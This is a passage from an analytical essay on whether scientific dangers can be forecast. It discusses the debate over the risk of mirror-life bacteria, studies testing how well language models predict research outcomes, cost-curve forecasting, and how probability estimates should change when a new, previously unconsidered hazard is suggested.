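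A chain of likely steps can have an unlikely end. If each of the last five claims in the table had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent. The figure of 70 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how someone can find every step convincing and still not expect the catastrophe. It also shows why this might not be much comfort, since 17 percent is an enormous risk when the loss includes much of life on Earth. Adamala and colleagues dealt with the missing probability by proposing a rule. Unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, they recommended, nobody should make it.

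Some of them had once hoped to make it themselves. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, a book by Ed Regis and George Church, who thought a mirror organism would be safely self-contained because it couldn't interact with the rest of life. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, Church had written in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us. He later signed the warning, though the chemistry had not changed in the meantime. A mirror organism that can't interact with our cells can't use their machinery, but our defences can't easily interact with it either, which may matter more if it can find food without our help. An assessor in 2010 could have had every relevant fact and still concluded that mirror organisms were safe.

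### What the dissenters dispute

The best-known dissent came from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025), in Nature, called a mirror organism "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group had needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has yet characterized. But he also wrote that organisms could in principle be recreated in mirror image, and that some of them might be harmful. Zhu therefore accepts the feasibility argument, which is compatible with his view that mirror organisms are far off.

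He also raised a doubt about the immune response. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than a single mirror protein does. Neha Kamat, a biomedical engineer, made a similar point at a workshop in Washington that September. Her slides in *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) listed defences that don't depend on handedness, such as the reactive forms of oxygen that immune cells release, and she suggested that these defences would still work but might be slower. The technical report had left some of this open. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that it was uncertain whether the cells that normally swallow bacteria could swallow and kill mirror ones.

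These doubts concern the weakest part of the third claim, the inference from a protein to a cell. They don't show that an infected person would recover, because the immune defence may act too slowly. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025 noted that mismatched molecules might also stop the bacterium from doing some of the things that make bacteria harmful, such as entering cells, and that nobody knows how far this would offset its escape from the immune system.

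The ecological dispute is over whether a mirror bacterium would reproduce faster than it died. Suppose that in a patch of soil, an ordinary species produces 1.0 new cells per existing cell each day and loses 1.0, of which viruses and predators kill 0.8. Its mirror image finds less food and produces only 0.3. If it escapes all viruses and predators, it loses only the other 0.2 and its numbers grow. If they still kill it at a quarter of the ordinary rate, it loses 0.4 and dies out.

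Nobody has measured these numbers for a mirror organism. Many single-celled predators feed indiscriminately and probably don't use handed signals to find prey, according to slides from the National Academies workshop in Washington where Kamat spoke. That would raise the mirror organism's losses, although a predator that swallowed a mirror cell might fail to digest it. One preprint concluded that ecological conditions "strongly limit" invasion. According to a critical reply on the Hypothesis annotation page of David Relman, a co-author of the Science article, the preprint's own models allow invasion once they include the deaths that ordinary bacteria suffer from predators and rivals. If so, the two sides disagree mostly about which deaths to count, and better measurements could reduce their disagreement.

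Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm", and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a UNESCO committee called for a moratorium. As the warning spread, some accounts stated it less cautiously, although no new experiment justified the stronger wording. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks "extraordinarily high", and *Danger in the mirror* describes the original warning as one about "an existential risk to humanity", a phrase that doesn't appear in the Science article.

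These bodies are also not independent sources. WHO relies on the Science article, and two of the article's authors took part in the British roundtable. A nonprofit that eleven of the article's authors advise requested the Washington workshop. Speakers at that workshop still disagreed widely. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records the discussion without endorsing any view, includes the remark that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports that at another 2025 workshop, 36 percent of those who answered a poll on the risk chose "don't know".

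Zhu's practical objection is that restrictions now would be premature, like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. The comparison is weak because engineers can switch off a faulty power station, but perhaps nobody could recall a released mirror bacterium. He is more persuasive when he proposes a checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from existing biological parts. He expects there would still be time to regulate after that. This is a forecast of how fast knowledge will grow, and the feasibility argument supports it no better than it supports the estimate by Adamala and colleagues that mirror life is at least a decade away.

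### Malthus and the defences nobody has invented

Once something has been correctly shown to be physically possible, later discoveries can't make it impossible. But the size of the danger can change every year, because it depends on what people can do in response, and their defences will also depend on future knowledge.

Malthus's forecast of famine went wrong at this point. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add the same amount of food every 25 years. If both start at 1, then after n periods the population is 2ⁿ and the food supply is 1 + n. After nine periods, or 225 years, there would be 512 people for every 10 portions of food.

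Malthus was right in 1798 that a population that keeps doubling will outrun a food supply that grows by equal steps, and no later discovery can change that. But his prediction also assumed that the food supply would grow by equal steps, which depended on what farmers and chemists would learn. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and fertilizer from that process now helps feed roughly half of the world's people. Malthus had shown that a danger was possible, but he also treated its size as something new knowledge would not change.

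Adamala and colleagues didn't quite make the same mistake of assuming that nobody will ever find a treatment. They considered several defences that don't exist yet, including mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, and argued that people could not deploy them across whole ecosystems. Because the obstacle is the size of the task, their argument also applies to many treatments that nobody has invented. The British experts agreed that some existing antibiotics could treat an infected patient but that nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

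The argument is weaker against a defence that spreads by itself, such as a virus that preys on mirror bacteria. In a passage that Hanks quotes in The Debrief, the technical report accepts that such viruses could reduce the bacteria's numbers but sees "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. This is a judgment about ecology, not a limit set by physical law, and a later discovery could overturn it. The report's case against relying on defences is still much better than Malthus's argument, because it holds even if defences improve, provided they arrive too late or reach too little of the world. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar practical conclusion and advises US policymakers to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies".

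Future knowledge can also increase a danger. If making mirror molecules becomes cheaper, more people will be able to attempt a mirror organism, even though its biology will be the same. An assessor should therefore date any statement about the size of a danger and list the defences assumed, but needn't do either for a statement that the danger is physically possible.

### When an AI system reports that a danger is feasible

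Suppose an AI system gives a funder a feasibility argument that a proposed programme could lead to a lethal organism. Even if the argument is sound, the funder can't refuse the programme for that reason alone, because a system drawing on a wide literature could probably produce thousands of such arguments.

The funder needs to ask what would be lost if a mirror organism were never made. Adamala and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria offer little benefit, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them, and they opposed new restrictions on most of that chemistry. If they are right, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies not making the organism, and the funder doesn't need to know whether that chance is 1 percent or 20 percent. But *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Biophysical Society of Japan symposium where one speaker argued that making mirror life would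 greatly speed up the search for new drugs and materials.

The argument might also be false, and failing to build the thing won't show that it is. "Known laws permit at least one lethal organism of this kind" is a claim that something can exist, so its defenders can always say that nobody has tried hard enough, as alchemists could about gold. Officials have to look for the mistake in the argument itself. Medieval inventors drew wheels with hinged weights that seemed to keep one side heavier, so that the wheel would turn forever. The parts all exist, but the wheel can't work because the complete machine would create energy. A system that only checks whether each part has a real counterpart would pass the design. Officials could test the system by giving it disguised designs for a few such machines and checking whether it rates them feasible.

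They can also ask for separate tests of the steps that rest on inference. For mirror bacteria, symmetry makes this possible without creating the organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients, which should match how well mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, a preprint from the company Panoplia Laboratories, tests mirror-image antibiotics on ordinary bacteria and proposes that they don't work, which would mean that the usual forms wouldn't work on mirror bacteria. A reviewer complained that much of this was already well established, but confirming a step is still useful when nobody can safely test the conclusion.

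## Forecasting stated results, rates and dates

Before biologists test mirror-image antibiotics on ordinary bacteria, they can state the possible results: the drugs kill the bacteria or they don't. Popper's argument allows forecasts of results like these, and of how fast a field will advance or when something will become cheap. A funder could use both sorts of forecast if they are accurate enough. Several groups have recently tested their accuracy, mostly by asking language models about research that was missing from the models' training data.

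### Four questions about each advance

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built one of the broadest tests, which they call CUSP, from 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The advances in natural science come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from widely read papers and from leaderboards. One language model turned the abstracts into questions, and a second model then checked them. Removing the faulty ones left 17,429, of four types:

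1. Will this advance happen by a stated date?
2. Which of four listed methods will achieve it?
3. How could somebody achieve it? (The model writes its own proposal.)
4. In which month will it appear?

One advance, from December 2025, concerned two drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. In mice, they strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models tested, predicted that nobody would show this by the end of that month. It also picked the wrong method from the list and predicted that the discovery would come in November 2029.

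Each model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end. The table gives the scores for advances that appeared after that date.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Will it happen? | Which method? | Own proposal (out of 10) | Average months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 12.6 |
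| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 35.9 |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 25% | | |

All six models beat random guessing at picking the method, GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. But none did much better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

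Picking a method from a list is easier than thinking of it, and the list already contains the new idea, because the model that wrote the list had read the abstract. The proposals are therefore a better test of foresight. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for *alignment*, which is roughly how well they matched what the researchers did. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

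The alignment score is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues define it in one place as a match with the published method and in another as whether the proposal addresses the problem. A proposal that differs from the published method might also work. An assessor of research hazards who asks whether anyone could reach a dangerous result needs to find only one workable route, and it needn't be the one somebody eventually takes.

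### What the scores measure

GPT-5.4 scored 49.1 percent on the yes-or-no questions, slightly below the 50 percent that always answering no would score by the same method. That method averages accuracy on the yes questions and accuracy on the no questions with equal weight, and always answering no would get 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second. Wu and colleagues instead compare GPT-5.4's score with the 57 percent of questions that anyone could get right by always answering no. That figure is not comparable because it is the share of all questions whose answer is no, 3,656 out of 6,411.

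GPT-5.4 still does no better than chance, but this is partly because of flaws in the questions. The question writer created questions with the answer "no" by altering real claims until the abstracts no longer supported them. One abstract in *Science* reported that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the oxide underneath. The question writer changed this to ask whether anyone would show it for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. With web search, GPT-5.4 found the article and answered yes, which was marked wrong because the abstract doesn't mention that size. Nobody had shown the altered claim to be false, and a chemist might well have answered yes too.

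With unrestricted web search, which lets a model look up what happened, GPT-5.4 chose the right method 95.6 percent of the time on a sample of the advances but got only 59.9 percent of the yes-or-no questions right. A question that a model can't answer even when it can look up the outcome is a poor test of its ability to forecast.

GPT-5.4 did only slightly better on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, which its training data could have described. It scored 1.2 percentage points higher on the earlier yes-or-no questions and 3.8 points higher at picking methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on the earlier yes-or-no questions. If the models failed because the future is unknown, they should have done much better on the earlier advances. So most of the failure has some other cause, such as badly made questions or models that don't make good use of their training data.

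The search experiment does give some evidence that the future is harder to predict. For advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right method 82 percent of the time without searching, 77 percent when it could search only material from before the cutoff, and 92 percent when it could search everything. Searching therefore helped only when it included the later literature. With only 123 advances in this comparison, the drop from 82 to 77 may be chance.

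The late dates should also be interpreted with care, because CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose ten advances will arrive, one a year over the next ten years, and nobody can tell which will come first. A sensible forecaster would date each one five or six years ahead. If a test includes only the two that arrived in the first two years, her dates will look about four years late, although they were right on average across all ten. Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the advances beat every model, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

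Wu and colleagues gave human participants the same background material as GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI, and the participants did better. They got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, and picked the right method 67 percent of the time, against 40 percent. This suggests that a careful reader can have some success with even these questions. But the participants answered after many of the advances had come out. They were told to skip any they recognised, but people can absorb a field's results without remembering the papers. GPT-4o also has the earliest cutoff of the six models, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat GPT-5.4.

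### Forecasts by newer models

All the models in CUSP are older than the best models of autumn 2026. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their questions had clear answers because they ran every experiment themselves. They took working programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or predicting taxi fares, and had AI systems propose 288 changes, half intended to improve a program and half to make it worse. One change added a second model to a program that identified the author of a passage and averaged the two models' predictions, which reduced the program's errors. The five models saw each proposed change, usually with the code, and predicted the new score.

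Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether a change would help or hurt 82 percent of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the real results (R² = 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect fit), while GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 0.94 on recognising abusive comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02. A funder who tested a model in one field would therefore learn little about how far to trust it in another.

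Bansal and colleagues report that all the models underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two units (a unit being the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But a good forecaster with incomplete information will do this too. A teacher who predicts exam marks from homework will guess too low for whoever comes top, because she can't tell who will have a good day. It is more useful to ask what happened when the model predicted a change of a given size. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the predictions for each real change, and its slope was 0.61. The line for the real changes given each prediction has a slope of R² divided by that figure:

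0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8.

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged about 0.8, so by this measure the model slightly overestimated the effects of the changes.

An accuracy of 82 percent is useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but it would be much less useful for finding dangerous research, which is rare. Suppose 1 programme in 1,000 is dangerous, and an assessor classifies both dangerous and harmless programmes correctly 82 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 programmes, the assessor would flag about 180 harmless ones and would probably flag the dangerous one.

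Forecasts that are often wrong can still be useful if the forecaster's confidence shows which ones are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, found that language models were right about 20 percent of the time however confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment to about 80 percent on those they thought most predictable. A funder could act on the experts' confident forecasts and ignore the rest, but could not sort the models' forecasts this way. In CUSP, however, GPT-5.4's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average when it chose between methods.

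These experiments all started from a question or a proposal that somebody had supplied. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, came closer to testing content prediction. They chose 87 prominent AI papers from May to September 2026, left out any that the models could recall from the title, and had five models play a version of Twenty Questions. The model being tested asks a question about the paper's main idea, lists possible answers and gives each a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the best answer, and the first model pays

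−log₂ p bits,

where p is the probability it gave to that answer. An answer that looked certain costs nothing, one with an even chance costs one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs about ten. The game ends when a judge accepts the model's description as essentially the same idea.

The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of help, the information in about seventy evenly balanced yes-or-no answers. Wen and colleagues proved that such a score sets a minimum for the chance that the model would reach the idea without help. For 69.9 bits, this minimum is about 1 in 10²¹. Any one particular idea is improbable, though, and a model can have good ideas without having that one. The kind of help needed is more revealing than the total. For Claude Opus 5, an average of 44 out of 72 bits went to keywords, which usually named concepts outside the model's first guesses.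 These concepts, which Popper said nobody could anticipate, had to come from someone who had read the paper.

Wen and colleagues found no significant tendency for later papers to be harder to predict. Like CUSP's results before and after the cutoff, this suggests that the models have trouble with new ideas in general, rather than with more distant ones in particular. Four months may be too short to show a difference, though.

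### Picking winners and guessing topics

Choosing between two existing ideas may be easier than producing a new one. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks. For each pair, a model had to pick the idea that scored higher on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 chose correctly 61.1 percent of the time. A far smaller model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 77.1 percent after training on pairs from the same collection.

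The small model had clearly learned something about which methods work, but not necessarily how to predict future results. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so the model could have learned which methods did best in those years. Mule and colleagues partly address this by also testing it on 705 pairs from other fields, using papers from 2024 onwards, and report that the skill carried over. It is encouraging for funders that training on a record of real results helped a small model more than general ability helped a large one, but nobody has a similar record of 11,000 examples showing whether research led to catastrophe.

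Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked language models to propose ideas without giving them options to choose from. They divided machine-learning research into 52 topics and chose 12 monthly dates, which gave 624 forecasting rounds. In each round, a model received papers on one topic from before the date and wrote five ideas for what researchers would do next. The model scored a hit if another language model judged that at least one idea matched a paper that appeared over roughly the next four months.

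OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a hit in 49 percent of rounds when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76 percent when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of the field. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 57 and 95 percent. A better understanding of the field is unlikely to explain the smaller model's higher scores. Li and colleagues had 832 of the forecasts rated without regard to whether they had come true, and found that Qwen2.5's were broader. Each round had an average of 313 later papers, so a broad idea had many chances to match one. This is the trade-off Rescher describes, in which a forecast becomes more secure as it becomes less detailed, although Li and colleagues couldn't establish how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from it.

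Training can make such forecasts more accurate. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models on papers from 2024 and scored their proposals by how closely each matched a paper from 2025. Training raised the best model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But every proposal began from a research question that a language model had extracted from one of the 2025 papers. Before training, the best model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers that had inspired the work. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from questions that already reflected where the research had gone.

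### Cost curves

Forecasts of speed and quantity avoid this difficulty, because nobody needs to know the idea that will bring the next improvement. The best-studied examples concern costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. The general form of *Wright's law* is

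C = C₁ x^(−b),

where x is the number made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first one, C is the cost now and b measures how fast people learn to make it more cheaply. A fall of 20 percent per doubling means that b is about 0.32.

Suppose a machine that assembles mirror-image proteins costs $100,000 when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, and that its cost follows this curve. By the time they have made 8,000, production has doubled three times, and the machine costs

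$100,000 × 0.8³ = $51,200.

Forecasting the cost doesn't require specifying which improvements will lower it, but predicting when it will reach a given level also requires a forecast of production. If production doubles every two years, the price will reach $51,200 in six years, but it may never fall that far if a funder stops paying for the research and nobody buys the machines.

When production grows steadily, Wright's law implies that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, which is easier to test. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using past prices for 53 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy. They repeatedly picked an earlier date, forecast later prices from the prices before it, and compared the forecast with what happened.

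They treated the logarithm of the cost as a walk that drifts downwards but takes a random step up or down each year. If the size of a typical random step is K, and the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from, the typical error after t years is

K √(t + t²/m).

The t under the square root comes from random steps adding up. The t²/m comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the average rate of decline. The effect of that error grows steadily with time and eventually exceeds that of the random steps. The table applies the formula to a product that costs $100 today and gets 10 percent cheaper each year, with K = 0.15 and twenty past yearly changes from which to estimate the rate.

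| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $77 to $105 |
| 5 | $59 | $41 to $86 |
| 10 | $35 | $20 to $62 |
| 20 | $12 | $5 to $31 |

After twenty years the top of the range is more than six times the bottom, but the forecast is still informative, because a price of $100 would be a surprise. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were somewhat larger than this simple formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the formula described past errors well. Their sample left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement, so the method can't identify those in advance.

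### Extending trends in AI

Forecasters have applied similar reasoning to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months from 2024 onwards. Over eighteen months, a length of one hour would grow to about six hours at the slower rate and about 23 hours at the faster rate. Two forecasters who agree that the trend will continue could therefore differ by a factor of nearly four only because they measured the trend from different years.

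The models in CUSP underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one question. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6 percent. Wu and colleagues asked the models when an AI system would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May, earlier than any of the models had forecast. The models made their forecasts before the result existed, so the selection that makes the other forecasts in CUSP look late doesn't apply here, but this is only one question.

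Trends in benchmark scores are also hard to extrapolate because scores can't exceed 100 percent. In April 2026 the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was 94.6 percent. The six models forecast a best score between 96 and 98 percent in October 2027. Progress on that test has to slow whether or not AI keeps improving, so forecasting what AI systems will be able to do requires a harder test or a different measure.

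### Masrani's objection to trends

Masrani would reject long forecasts of this sort because they extend trends instead of applying laws. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he imagines a child who grows one foot in her first year and another in her second. Extending that trend would make her fifty feet tall at age fifty. Masrani sees the same mistake in longtermists' estimates of how many people will ever live, which multiply lives per century by a number of centuries and reach figures as high as 10⁴⁵.

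His objection is right about anyone who extends a trend without limit, but he concedes that people may extend trends some distance. He doesn't say how far, so it is hard to tell which forecasts he has refuted. He calls the claim that AI will match human abilities within fifty years "completely nonsensical". The claim may be badly supported, but it is clear enough for people to check later whether it was true.

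Farmer and Lafond's method provides part of the missing rule. It uses the errors in past forecasts to estimate how far a new one may be wrong, so it doesn't assume that a trend will continue exactly. Based on the figures in the table, someone who needs to know the cost within a factor of two can be fairly confident about next year but not about twenty years from now. A supporter of Masrani can reply that if the next discovery changes the technology more than any discovery in the sample did, the real error could lie far outside the estimated range.

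Popper's complaint was narrower than Masrani's. In a passage that Masrani quotes, Popper accuses historicists of "a poverty of imagination" because they cannot imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear. A forecaster can answer this complaint by stating the conditions the trend depends on. For solar panels to keep getting cheaper, these might include conditions such as factories continuing to expand and raw materials not running short. The forecast is then conditional, and it is only as good as the reasons for expecting those conditions to last.

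Trends can also speed up, which may be worse for an assessor of hazards than if they stop. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about $3 million for October 2009. But laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of fragments of DNA at the same time, and the actual cost that month was about $70,000, less than a fortieth of the forecast. Popper said nobody could take this sort of discovery into account in advance.

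### When to look again

An assessor can use a rate to decide when to look at a field again. Suppose that a step in making a dangerous organism needs the product in the table above, and that biosecurity officials think many more people will attempt the step once the price falls from $100 to $30. The central forecast reaches $30 after about eleven years, but the bottom of the two-thirds range reaches it after about seven, so there is about one chance in six that the price will have fallen to $30 by then. Officials who must not be late should therefore plan to have safeguards ready by the seventh year. They should also check the actual price every year, since the genome example shows how quickly a forecast can become useless.

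Officials can do this without knowing how manufacturers will cut the price, but only if somebody has already recognised that the step is dangerous. Otherwise they won't know which price to watch. Counting discoveries doesn't identify dangerous steps either. CUSP gathered an average of 176 advances a month with fairly modest variation, so someone could have reasonably guessed the next month's number, but that guess would not have shown whether the advances included a better battery or a new way to make a virus spread.

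## Dangers that nobody has yet described

Officials who watch a price or wait for a test result already know which danger they are looking for. But some hazard judgments, such as "Nothing dangerous will turn up here", depend on ideas that nobody can state yet, and Popper's argument applies fully to these. An assessor can't describe a danger that nobody has thought of, but she can ask how much to allow for the possibility of one.

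### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. He summarizes the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*:

1. At any given time, scientists know of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence well.
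2. Later scientists think of a radically different theory, and the earlier evidence turns out to support it just as well.
3. This has happened again and again in almost every field.
4. Today's evidence therefore probably supports theories that nobody has thought of yet.

One of Stanford's examples is mechanics, which passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to today's theories. He says the earlier scientists had never thought of the later theories, rather than having considered and rejected them. He accepts that history offers only fallible evidence for his conclusion. Fermi's misreading of his uranium experiments roughly fits the pattern, although Noddack had come close to suggesting fission.

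Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists miss promising alternatives and finds this unsurprising. He denies that it makes present theories untrustworthy, because parts of a theory can survive when the whole does not. He argues that the parts most likely to survive are those that give experimenters enough causal knowledge to manipulate something systematically. Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed it had negative charge, and experiments that relied on this kept working.

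This reply supports upper limits and feasibility arguments, which mostly rely on properties that physicists have worked with for a long time. It gives much less support to a claim that a field is safe. What physicists knew in 1934 about the charge of the uranium nucleus didn't need revising, but they didn't yet know that the nucleus could split. Even if we know which beliefs will survive, we don't know what later scientists will discover, and the danger may come from those discoveries.

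Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a theory has an unconceived rival depends on how the scientific community works and how long ago it accepted the theory. The same reasoning applies to dangers. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a field contains a serious danger nobody has described, and that researchers would have a 10 percent chance of noticing it in any one year. If a year passes and nobody notices anything, the probability of the danger falls to 47 percent. After twenty such years, it is 11 percent. Researchers have not yet had time to notice dangers in an unexplored line of research, so the lack of reported dangers is almost no evidence that it is safe.

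### Why ordinary probability struggles

An invented example shows what happens when somebody thinks of a new danger. A funder is considering a programme on fungi that botanists have found in high mountain pastures. Cattle have died there, and a vet found no infection. The assessor asks what the most serious danger from the fungi is, and assigns a probability of 50 percent to "none", 30 percent to a toxin and 20 percent to an infection that people could catch. Then a botanist suggests that the fungi might cause a grass disease that could spread to wheat.

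The standard rule for changing probabilities, *conditionalization*, is no help to her. If she learns that A is true, her new probability for B should be

P(A and B) / P(A).

If tests ruled out a toxin in the fungi, for instance, she would remove the toxin from her list and divide the other two figures by 0.7, which gives 71 percent for "none" and 29 percent for infection. But her three original figures already add up to 100 percent, and the rule only moves probability among the possibilities on her list. A plant disease is not on the list, so no evidence could give it any probability under this rule.

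Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, stresses that encountering a possibility we had never considered differs from observing something we had considered impossible. The assessor hadn't thought about a plant disease at all, and once she does, it may seem quite plausible. She had no opinion about it before, so her new opinion has no earlier one to agree with.

### The catch-all hypothesis

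As *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that a reasoner consider the hypotheses people have seriously proposed so far, plus a *catch-all hypothesis* that the truth is something else. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the reasoner can give it some of the catch-all's probability.

Suppose the assessor had reserved 10 percent for dangers that nobody had described, and had reduced her other figures to 45, 27 and 18 percent. When the botanist suggests plant disease, the assessor can give it 6 of the 10 points and keep 4 in reserve, without changing her other figures. But if she finds the suggestion convincing enough to deserve 30 percent, the reserve is too small, and she has to take the rest from the possibilities she had already named.

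The catch-all also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a chemist tests the fungi for toxins before the botanist speaks, and finds none. The assessor expects that result 95 percent of the time if the fungi are harmless or infectious, and 10 percent of the time if they contain a toxin. She can't say how often to expect it if the danger is something nobody has described. She can therefore honestly report only that the probability of the catch-all, which was 10 percent before the test, is now somewhere between zero, if such a danger would never produce that result, and about 14 percent, if it always would.

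In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all hypothesis makes sense to the person who holds it. To understand "everything else", she would seem to need a grasp of all the possibilities, including those she can't describe. They admit this objection may go too far, because we often have opinions about things we can't specify precisely. But they see no good reason to think rationality requires a catch-all.

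A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the catch-all by its effects, for example as "these fungi will cause serious harm in some way that isn't on the list." That claim is clear enough to check later. The assessor then knows what she has reserved the 10 percent for, although she still doesn't know what evidence to expect from such a danger.

### Growing awareness

Economists and philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility *growing awareness*. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it that doesn't need a catch-all. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. If A and B are two of the old possibilities, P is the probability before the discovery and P₊ is the probability after it, then

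P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the assessor gives plant disease a probability of 30 percent, this rule requires her to multiply each of her original figures by 0.7. A toxin therefore remains one and a half times as likely as an infection, as it was before the botanist spoke. The rule doesn't determine what probability to give the new possibility, which is often what a funder most wants to know. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to learn of things they can't yet imagine and therefore assign a probability to such discoveries in advance.

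Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement. In one of their counterexamples, your partner tells you she has to work late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely, relative to an ordinary friendship, than it did before, and it isn't irrational to change your mind in this way.

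The botanist's suggestion can have the same effect. The dead cattle were the assessor's main reason for suspecting a toxin. If the fungi kill grass, the herd may simply have starved, whether or not the fungi can also infect people. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they kill grass. If they don't, her original figures stand. If they do, the deaths no longer point to a toxin, so she gives a toxin only 5 percent, leaves infection at 20 percent and gives the other 75 percent to plant disease as the most serious danger. Her new probability for a toxin is

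0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%,

while infection stays at 20 percent. The two are now equally likely, so the ratio has changed for a good reason.

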